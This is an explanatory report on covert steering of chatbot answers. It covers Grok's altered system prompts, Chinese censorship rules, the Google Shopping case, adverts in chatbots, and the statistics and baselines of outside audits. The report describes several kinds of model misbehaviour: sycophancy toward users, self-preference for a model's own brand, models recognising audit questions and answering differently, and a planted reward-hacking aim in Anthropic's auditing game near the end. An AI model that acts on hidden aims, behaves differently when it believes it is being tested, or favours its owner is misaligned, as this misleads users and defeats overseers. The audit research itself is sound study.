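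Smith and colleagues' early interviews suggest that disclosure can help people who are already uneasy see more clearly how a chatbot is steering them. One participant sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me" but could not tell how, and the tags beneath the messages made the pushing clearer. The first version of the chatbot was often so blatant that people recognised its aim without help, and Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment.

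DiGiuseppe and Robison's results show how easily a warning can lead people to allege bias they haven't detected. Republicans who had read that ChatGPT leaned left became more likely to say that it was biased against their party, as did Democrats who had read that it leaned right. Both groups had talked to the same model with the same instructions to argue for the economists' view, so at least some of them must have been repeating what they had read in the warning.

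Orchinik and Rand's general warning would better suit a four-cell test of whether people notice slant, because it mentions possible motives without naming a side. But they had no honest adviser for comparison, and they report how much opinions and trust changed, not how many people noticed the slant.

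## Cases from products in use

The researchers in those experiments wrote the chatbots' hidden instructions, so they knew what each chatbot was meant to do. With a commercial product, outsiders usually have to infer this from the answers. The best evidence that a company has steered its users is the hidden instruction itself, an admission, or a law that requires slanted answers.

### Grok's changing instructions

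Most of the well-documented cases involve Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers questions publicly on Elon Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, a line in Grok's system prompt briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and reversed the change. This is nearly a textbook case of covert steering, because the instruction shielded the company's owner from criticism. It is unclear whether anyone senior approved the instruction.

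Someone changed Grok's prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. For several hours, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change was unauthorised, bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

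xAI didn't say in its statement who was responsible. Grok told one user that it was a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's account of its maker's affairs is poor evidence. Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa, which suggests a motive but doesn't show that he was involved. Someone added the instruction deliberately, but nobody outside xAI knows whether its leaders wanted it.

Musk was openly involved in later changes. When Grok's answer to a user was that misinformation and disinformation were the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning". The answer then became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, WBUR (2025) reports. By July 8, the system prompt instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate, according to Fortune (2025).

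The New York Times measured the effect of these instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts xAI had used. By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences*, 2025).

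A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This comparison is much better evidence of steering than a one-sided answer because it links the slant to the instructions. The leftward movement also shows how imprecise such instructions are. In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI had told it to be politically incorrect. The company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

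These later changes were only partly covert. Musk publicly complained about Grok's answers and said he would change them, and xAI had begun to publish its prompts. However, Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, found that the published history lacked a line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies. Someone who asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent would not have known about the tilt unless they had followed all this.

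### Slant without a known order

Other answers have favoured Musk's views without any sign that xAI asked for this. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

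Grok repeated its system prompt to Willison, who found nothing in it about Musk's views. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so used Musk's opinion as a guide to its own. When he changed the question to ask whom "one" should support, Grok ran a broader search and produced a table of arguments from both sides. On July 15, xAI gave a similar explanation and added an instruction to answer from independent analysis.

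If this explanation is right, the episode was not covert steering, although it could have influenced users in the same way. xAI also removed the convenient slant after users pointed it out.

In November 2025, Grok posted extravagant praise of Musk, including the claim that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that many of the posts then disappeared. Musk said users had manipulated Grok into saying these things. The praise was so absurd that it is unlikely to have been part of anyone's plan.

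A larger political slant appeared before the 2026 midterm elections. On October 21, the research team Convovo, with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races. The team asked each question three times through the companies' developer interfaces, allowed web searches and required a single name. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts behind the headline percentages.

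| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Grok 4.7 (xAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused to choose | 313 | 375 |

The two models seem to have reached these answers in different ways. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in a test of 30 races without web search, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. With search, 39% of Grok's answers drew on a conservative Christian voting guide and 23% on the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is largely built into the trained model, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

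None of this establishes intent. GPT's slant was at least as strong as Grok's, and no known instruction from OpenAI explains it. A demand for one name may also lead a search engine to voting guides, because those are the pages that make endorsements. Convovo noticed that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that an LLM reads) that users could neither see nor remove. These might contain political instructions or just routine text. By late 2025, xAI's published prompts included text that the company adds to developers' requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

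The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, but Parikh got similar recommendations from them with simple rewording. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is objective by default and that the test does not reflect normal use.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) studied conditions closer to normal use. Just before the vote, 160 Americans asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. Memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what it emphasised. This looks like flattery rather than steering, because the answers moved in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans.

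### Limits required by the Chinese state

The Chinese government requires companies to steer their chatbots' answers, so the intent is clear. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. The rules are public, but chatbots do not label the answers that the rules have shaped.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's and Meta's models. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They were more restrictive even in English, so the language of the question cannot fully explain the difference.

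Users can see a refusal, which may alert them to the censorship, but they are less likely to notice a false or incomplete answer. One of the Chinese models described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The cause is uncertain even in this case. The company might have trained the model to avoid the subject, or the model might have learned from censored websites that hardly mention Liu and then made something up. So although the law explains the overall pattern, it doesn't explain every bad answer.

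### Google Shopping

Google's search engine is a well-documented example, from before today's chatbots, of a trusted tool favouring its owner. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The Commission found that Google had placed this service prominently, in some countries since 2008, and had demoted rivals using algorithms that it did not apply to its own service. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page.

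To prove this, the Commission analysed 5.2 terabytes of real search results, along with traffic data and Google's internal documents. One document from 2006 said that Google's original shopping service "simply doesn't work". After the demotions, traffic to some rivals fell by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany. Traffic to Google's own service in Britain increased 45-fold.

Google argued that it had been improving its results for users. A better service would have drawn more clicks wherever it appeared, so the Commission cited evidence on the effect of position alone, including a finding that moving the top result to third place cuts its clicks by about half.

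The case shows deliberate design, but the Commission applied competition law, which protects rivals and the market, so it did not have to prove that Google meant to deceive anyone. Users could see Google's shopping results at the top of the page, but not that Google had pushed the alternatives down. Like the search experiments, the case doesn't separate the effect of users' trust in Google from the effect of a result's position.

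Foundem, a British price-comparison site and a rival of Google, complained to the European Commission in November 2009. The EU's highest court rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024, nearly 15 years later.

### Adverts in chatbots

Chatbot companies now have a similar commercial reason to tilt their answers. In May 2025, Google began showing adverts to desktop users in AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, and by December it had extended them to eleven more countries. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT adverts were reportedly bringing in money at a rate of about \$100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table*.

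The companies have mixed adverts and answers to different degrees. Qiu and Mei found that ChatGPT shows adverts below its answers to users of its free and cheapest plans, while Google's adverts can appear above, below or within an AI Overview. Microsoft places adverts in Copilot's search and answers. Meta uses what people say to its AI to choose adverts elsewhere on its platforms. Meta can do this without changing the answers, but it gives the company a reason to keep people talking about things they might buy. Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that its shopping assistant, Rufus, might use the conversation to write text to accompany a sponsored product. The assistant would then be writing part of the advert, and a label on the product alone might not make this clear.

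According to Qiu and Mei, the companies' official documents commonly describe adverts as clearly labelled and visually separate. OpenAI goes further by promising to keep its answers independent. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes Sam Altman as writing that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". Altman had earlier called advertising a "last resort", so a promise about business plans may not last. Labels can also become less noticeable over time. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the coloured background of Google's adverts gradually turned white, and describes ChatGPT's grey box and "Sponsored" label as barely distinct from the answer.

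It is much harder to check whether payments affect the answers than whether an advert has a label, which anyone can do. An investigator could compare the answers that paying subscribers and users of the free version receive, but would find no difference if a company tilted both in the same way. Salvi and colleagues note that such systems are difficult to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. The public evidence that the answers are independent therefore consists mostly of the companies' own statements.

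Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that most models would help a deployer break such a promise. Users can defend themselves with little effort, however. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the most effective request a user could add cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's. But users have to think of making the request, and they have less reason to do so if they believe that nobody is paying for the recommendation.

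### Agents that buy for the user

When an AI agent completes the purchase, the user has even less to check. Salvi and colleagues cite industry figures suggesting that about 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Many of them probably chose the product themselves. If an agent chooses it, the user may not see the alternatives or why the agent rejected them, and can't easily ask for a table comparing the products.

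When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that product results were unsponsored and that items available through its checkout got no preference. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each sale made through the checkout. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would rank them partly by whether they used the checkout. OpenAI disclosed this, so it is not covert, and a quicker checkout may well suit the user, but the ranking still depended partly on a feature that earned OpenAI money.

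Sellers can also aim adverts at the agent instead of the user. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures adverts from servers that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. Such advertising becomes covert steering only if the deployer takes part, for example by accepting a share of the revenue without telling the user.

### What exposure cost

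The known cases offer only modest support for the argument that the risk of losing users deters deployers from steering.

| Case | Who found it | How quickly | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and misinformation, February 2025 | Users of X | While the block was in place, which was brief | xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee |
| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | Users of X | Within hours | The replies stopped the same day; xAI explained more than a day later |
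| Grok's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Users who saw its reasoning | Within days of Grok 4's release | xAI changed the prompt by July 15 |
| Google Shopping | A rival company | More than a year | A €2.42 billion fine, about eight years after the complaint |

Exposure made xAI quickly reverse particular instructions, but within two months of the South African episode the company again used the system prompt to shift Grok's politics. Accounts of these incidents describe embarrassment but give no figures for lost users. The US Department of Defense still announced a contract with xAI worth up to \$200 million on July 14, 2025, days after Grok had praised Hitler.

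Google does not seem to have lost many users either. Its share of searches was above 90% in most European countries when the Commission fined it, and it stayed dominant afterwards. The fine was about 3% of its parent company's revenue the previous year. Few people would change their search engine over the ranking of price-comparison sites, and many probably never heard about it. Users of Chinese chatbots who dislike the censorship cannot avoid it by switching to a competing service in China, because those services must follow the same rules.

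Blaming an individual also limits the damage to the company. In the formal models, an adviser can keep its credibility after a bad tip if the tip might have been an honest mistake. The Grok cases suggest that a company can likewise keep its credibility after people discover an actual instruction, if an employee might have added it without permission.

The evidence against the reputation argument is still limited. Some of Grok's users may have liked its move to the right and so had no reason to leave. OpenAI's promises suggest that it expects users to trust it less if answers are paid for. When it announced the adverts, it said that people rely on ChatGPT for important and personal tasks. If a company were caught taking money to have its chatbot recommend a medicine, the chatbot might lose far more users than Grok did.

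### Why the record is mostly clumsy

People noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa because the remarks appeared in answers about baseball. If the instruction had affected only answers about South Africa, and only slightly, it might have gone unnoticed for months. Platformer predicted that such interventions would become subtler and more personal.

Known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common quiet steering is. Suppose the public discovers nine in ten blatant cases but only one in a thousand quiet ones. If there were ten blatant cases and no quiet ones, we would expect to know of nine. Adding a hundred quiet cases would raise that number only to 9.1, so the public record would look much the same.

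Grok may also dominate the list because it is easy to watch. Its replies on X are public, so thousands of people can compare them, while most chatbots answer in private. Its owner announces many of his complaints on X, and xAI publishes prompts that most of its competitors keep secret. Grok's share of the known cases is therefore a poor measure of whether, or how much, it steers more than its rivals.

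The lack of known quiet cases is still some evidence that there aren't many, because employees can leak instructions that users would never detect. If each secret scheme had a one-in-five chance of leaking within a year, a hundred schemes would produce about 20 leaks, so hearing of none would be strong evidence that there weren't that many. With only three schemes, the chance of hearing of none would be about even. Nobody knows the real leak rate, and it is probably lower when the steering happens in training, because a choice of data or rewards can look like ordinary engineering to most of the people involved.

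The selection problem also affects the evidence on how much exposure harms a company. A company with a lot of trust to lose will either avoid steering or do it carefully, so the companies that get caught are disproportionately those that were careless or had little to fear. Grok's survival after its scandals therefore does not show that a more trusted adviser would survive similar ones.

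## Audits from outside

In an outside audit, researchers test a system only by asking it questions and analysing the answers. They can ask thousands of questions, so they are much more likely than any single user to find quiet steering that never becomes a scandal. An audit doesn't measure what users believe, so it can't test the payoff claim. But it limits how much the concealment claim matters, because auditors may still detect a tilt that trusting users overlook.

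### Swapping the names

Many audits copy a method from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. To audit a shopping chatbot, an auditor could write descriptions of two vacuum cleaners, one clearly better, and ask which to buy. The auditor would label the better one model A in half of the questions and model B in the other half.

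A chatbot that ignored the names would choose A half the time overall, however strongly it preferred the better description. If a chatbot chooses A 70% of the time when A has the better description and 40% of the time when A has the worse one, the average is 55%, so it is favouring A's name.

The method can also test for bias toward a political party or the deployer. An auditor can request one essay defending a Republican health policy and another defending a Democratic one, or describe the same complaint twice, once about the deployer and once about a rival.

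Auditors ask each question several times because an LLM's answers vary, and they change the order of the options in case the LLM tends to pick the first one. If the answers are essays rather than choices, someone has to rate their slant, ideally without knowing which system or setting produced them. Other LLMs now do much of this rating.

### How many answers an auditor needs

A balanced chatbot could easily choose A in 55 of 100 answers by luck. Auditors commonly accept a 5% chance of accusing a balanced chatbot and want an 80% chance of catching a tilted one. To tell a 55% tilt from an even split on those terms, they need

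$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 783$$

answers. The 1.96 and the 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A 60% tilt would take only 194 answers, and a 52% tilt about 4,900. A program can collect 783 answers within hours, while a user who asked for one recommendation a day would need more than two years.

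The calculation holds only if every answer is independent, and repeated answers to the same question are not. If an auditor asks 100 questions eight times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 800 answers provide only as much information as about 178 independent ones, too few to reliably detect even a 60% tilt. Adding new questions therefore helps more than repeating the same ones.

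It also assumes that the auditor knows the right baseline is 50%. An auditor who has to measure the baseline, for example by questioning a second chatbot, needs about 1,565 answers from each chatbot, which is four times as many in total as an auditor who already knows it.

### What would an unsteered adviser say?

When the auditor writes the product descriptions and swaps the names between them, an unsteered adviser should recommend each name 50% of the time. But real users ask about real products, and one may be better. If B is quieter and cheaper, an honest adviser might recommend A only 20% of the time, and an even split would be a sign of steering toward A. The auditor therefore has to estimate what an unsteered adviser would have answered, and every way of doing this has problems.

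*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" as the standard for answers to political questions. The best answer is the one that the same percentage of people on each side say fairly includes their view, with that percentage as high as possible. An answer that 60% of each side considers fair would therefore beat one that 80% of one side and 40% of the other consider fair.

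Stray rejects the simpler rule that an adviser should change nobody's mind. A model trained to have no effect on opinions might hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep people from changing their minds when they have good reason to. So if conversations with a chatbot move voters towards one candidate, that alone doesn't prove the chatbot is biased.

Testing for equal approval is expensive because every answer needs its own survey. People may also approve of an answer because they don't know what it left out, which is a serious weakness when steering works by omission. The test doesn't work for topics without opposing sides to poll, such as a comparison of vacuum cleaners.

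Comparing a chatbot with its competitors is a cheaper way to audit it. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an audit of six models before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers gave the models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues and compared the 148,000 resulting texts with the parties' positions. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

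When two models disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is biased. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT and Grok agreed in fewer than 10% of races in Convovo's audit of voting advice. Even six models can share a bias. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a University of Waterloo study in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović gave six chatbots policy dilemmas. One was whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration if this reduced their emissions savings by 1%. Half of the questions presented the plan as new, and half as an existing policy that the user might repeal.

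Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so comparing the chatbots with one another would have largely missed the bias. The paired questions revealed it without anyone deciding whether turbines should pause. Some caution about change is reasonable, since new policies have drawbacks too. Deployers also have no obvious reason to order a general preference for existing policy.

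A third baseline is the same model without the product's instructions, which The New York Times approximated when it compared versions of Grok. This comes closest to isolating what the deployer added, but it misses any slant from training. The two versions may also differ for reasons other than steering. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 long conversations with ChatGPT through the consumer website and through the interface for developers. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, delusion reinforcement and similar behaviour through the developer interface. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

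Auditors can also add instructions themselves to learn what steering would look like. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, asked seven models 70 political questions, ten times each, with no added persona and with each of 12 ideological personas. Some models' answers shifted much further than others', so the same instruction could visibly change one product's answers and barely affect another's.

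Independent experts could rank competing products, and the auditor could check whether the adviser departs from their ranking in the sponsor's favour. This should work better for vacuum cleaners, whose suction and noise anyone can measure, than for novels. A simpler audit checks whether the adviser favours the sponsor's products over similar ones. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2021 audit by Dash and colleagues, which found that Amazon's recommender systems favoured its own brands over comparable products from other sellers. That finding depends on the judgement that the products were comparable.

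### The companies' own tests

AI companies use similar methods to test their models for political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing political perspectives. A Claude model judged whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic's two models were even-handed in 94% and 95% of cases, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

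Anthropic wrote the test and supplied the judge, which is a conflict of interest, although its own models did not rank first. When it used GPT-5 as a second judge, the two judges agreed 92% of the time, while human judges in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they overlook the same things, or they can differ on what counts as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked.

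The comparison also ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can appreciably affect the result, so GPT-5's 89% may not hold for ChatGPT, the product built on it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and dismissing the user's view. The models were nearly objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

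OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI's test leaves out web search, although choosing sources is one of the easiest ways to tilt an answer. In Convovo's audit, Grok's preference for Republicans depended on search.

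Neither test covers commercial advice. A company could do well on both and still favour a sponsor's vacuum cleaner.

### Different questions, different verdicts

Independent tests of political slant have produced quite different results for the same companies' models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test based on questions from Westwood and colleagues' study of perceived slant. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

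| Audit | What the models had to do | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Help people on opposing sides | Even-handed in 89% of pairs | Even-handed in 96% of pairs |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Answer political questions | Almost always left-leaning arguments only | Left-leaning arguments more often, on average |
| Chalmers University of Technology, 2026 | Write about Swedish political issues | Mostly neutral | Out of line on migration, crime and gender |
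| 林, October 2026 | Name one candidate | 97% Democrats | 92% Republicans |

The audits tested different versions of the models, which could explain some of the disagreement. They also measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still mention only one side when a user asks an open question. Anthropic's method would miss that kind of slant, the kind a deployer could use most easily.

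The percentages in the last row leave out refusals and minor candidates. Out of all 1,437 answers from each model, 75% of GPT's chose Democrats and 66% of Grok's chose Republicans. The same model can look strongly partisan or refuse almost every question, depending on how the auditor asks. 林 reports that when Convovo listed the candidates and switched off web search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT.

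### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

Most of these tests used fresh sessions with no information about the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton instead ran its audit through people's own accounts, and found that memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's side. The 160 participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races. They installed a browser extension that asked questions such as where the Senate candidates stood on corruption and whom to vote for if they cared most about the cost of living.

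The extension sent each question to ChatGPT twice with memory on and twice with it off. One LLM from Anthropic and one from OpenAI then rated all four answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which had used memory. To allow for ChatGPT's ordinary variation, the researchers took the average gap in ratings between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average gap between two answers in the same setting.

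The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. A few answers changed much more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a balanced answer without memory but was advised to vote for the Democratic candidate when memory was used.

This design is good at detecting personalisation but would miss a tilt that affected everyone. If OpenAI had shifted every answer one point towards the Democrats, the difference between the two settings would have stayed the same. The project calls its findings preliminary and notes that ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

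### Audits of shopping advice

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 product questions from real chat logs to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

ChatGPT's picks nevertheless varied from one answer to the next. On average, two of its answers to the same question shared only 18% of the products on their combined list, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are slightly too low because the same phone under two names counted as two products. Even so, the answers varied so much that a few extra recommendations of a sponsor's product would be hard to spot.

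Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also sent each question to the developer interface a fraction of a second after recording the consumer website's answer. For ChatGPT, the website and developer interface shared only 12% of the domains they cited. Ordinary variation explains some of this gap, since two answers from the consumer website shared only 26%. The researchers still have good reason to warn against auditing shopping advice through the developer interface alone. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) raises the same concern about chatbot tests more generally.

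*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found much more consistency. Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each recommended their favourite brand or other option in 70% to 76% of answers, averaged across product categories and other topics. The two results may be compatible, since a chatbot could keep recommending Samsung but name a different phone each time. The paper describes such persistent preferences as inappropriate for a neutral adviser, but the favourite may be the best brand, or the one that appears most often in the training data. Neither audit tested whether payments affected the recommendations.

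### What an audit can miss

An auditor who always asks questions the same way may mistake sycophancy for a fixed political slant. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose only to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

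Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning user when they recognise an audit. When asked to describe the likely user, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses, often because of the multiple-choice format. These descriptions may not reveal what drives the models' answers. But telling the models outright that the user was an academic auditor made little difference, which fits the explanation.

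Audits that vary the user's identity can reveal patterns that an audit with a single type of user would miss. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed randomly assigned political views through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else, while Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

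Steering confined to a narrow topic is harder to find. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another, and so look moderate on average. An auditor can test each topic separately, but this takes many answers. Checking 500 product categories with 783 answers each would take nearly 400,000 answers, and about 25 categories would look tilted by chance alone. A threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% would raise the total to about 1.1 million answers.

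Audits of that size are feasible. MIT researchers collected 16 million responses about an election, according to Fortune (2025). But a deployer could steer users only in the week before a sale, and an audit the week after would miss it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that researchers can't see what a chatbot used to say, and argues that they need more than one-off audits.

Updates cause a similar problem even if nobody is hiding anything. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model through the same developer interface two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. *KBF* (2026) uses a service's answers to factual questions as a fingerprint, so that outsiders can check whether it still runs the same model. A mismatch would be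 a reason for auditors to repeat their tests, but a change to the system prompt alone might not affect the fingerprint.

A deployer could also give auditors better answers than it gives customers. Thousands of similar questions from an account with no history are easy to recognise, and Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models can often recognise a test from its format. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used fresh browser sessions and home internet connections across the Netherlands, which would make their questions harder to recognise. Auditors who use real accounts, as in the Princeton audit, are even harder to detect, although a deployer might notice 160 people asking the same scripted questions.

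### Favouring the owner without an order

Even a tilt in the deployer's favour doesn't prove that the deployer intended it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with their own name or a competitor's. On the public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the developer interface, the figures were 51% and 53%, and the preference disappeared.

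Telling a model that it is ChatGPT can be enough to make it favour ChatGPT, so an auditor who finds this preference might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had instructed the model to praise itself. Lehr and colleagues restored the preference by adding one line to the system prompt that told the model it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Gemini, it preferred Gemini. GPT-4o also favoured OpenAI over Google when told it was ChatGPT, and Google over OpenAI when told it was Gemini.

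The effect carried over to advice, though the differences were small. Posing as a hospital representative, the researchers asked how safe a medical chatbot was. When GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 out of 7 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it identified as Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect.

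A hospital that followed this advice might buy from OpenAI for a bad reason, and OpenAI would profit. But the cause could be a line in the instructions that only tells the chatbot its name, which almost any company would include. To distinguish that from an order to favour the company's products, someone has to read the rest of the instructions and find out how the company trained the model.

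## Inside access and legal duties to disclose

An auditor with inside access can look for the cause of a slanted answer. That access can cover the deployer's instructions, logs and training data, the model's internals, and the staff who built the product. A deployer that opens only one of these to inspection can still steer answers through another.

### What each kind of access shows

The table takes the case of a deployer that secretly accepts money to have its chatbot recommend vacuum cleaner A.

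| Access | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | A written instruction to favour A | Steering through training, search or ranking, and any line the company left out |
| Logs | How often the chatbot recommended A to real users, and when | Why it did so |
| Training data and rewards | Examples or scoring rules that favour A | Instructions added after training |
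| Model internals | A learned preference for A | Who wanted it, and any steering outside the model |
| Staff and documents | The contract with A's maker and who approved it | Whatever staff don't know or won't admit |

Logs record real conversations, so the deployer can't hide a tilt by giving the auditor specially balanced answers. They also cover past conversations, so an auditor could still find a tilt that lasted only for the week before a sale. But logs contain a lot of private material, and on their own they are no better evidence of intent than an outside audit.

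Published prompts are the only kind of inside access open to every user, but users must rely on the deployer to publish every line, which xAI did not do for Grok.

Documents and interviews are the best evidence of intent. If the logs show that recommendations of product A jumped on March 1, and the deployer's contract with A's maker began the same day, few people would think it was a coincidence. The European Commission combined evidence in this way in its Google Shopping case against Google.

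### Searching for a planted aim

Researchers have trained a hidden aim into a model to test whether auditors could find it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the aim was reward hacking, or earning high marks from the system that grades a model's answers instead of doing what users want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four competing teams found it.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI auditors replay it, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and reading its internals. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI auditor found the aim in 13% of runs. Auditors tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling findings from many auditors raised the success rate to 42%. Both rates may be lower on other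 models, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the auditors.

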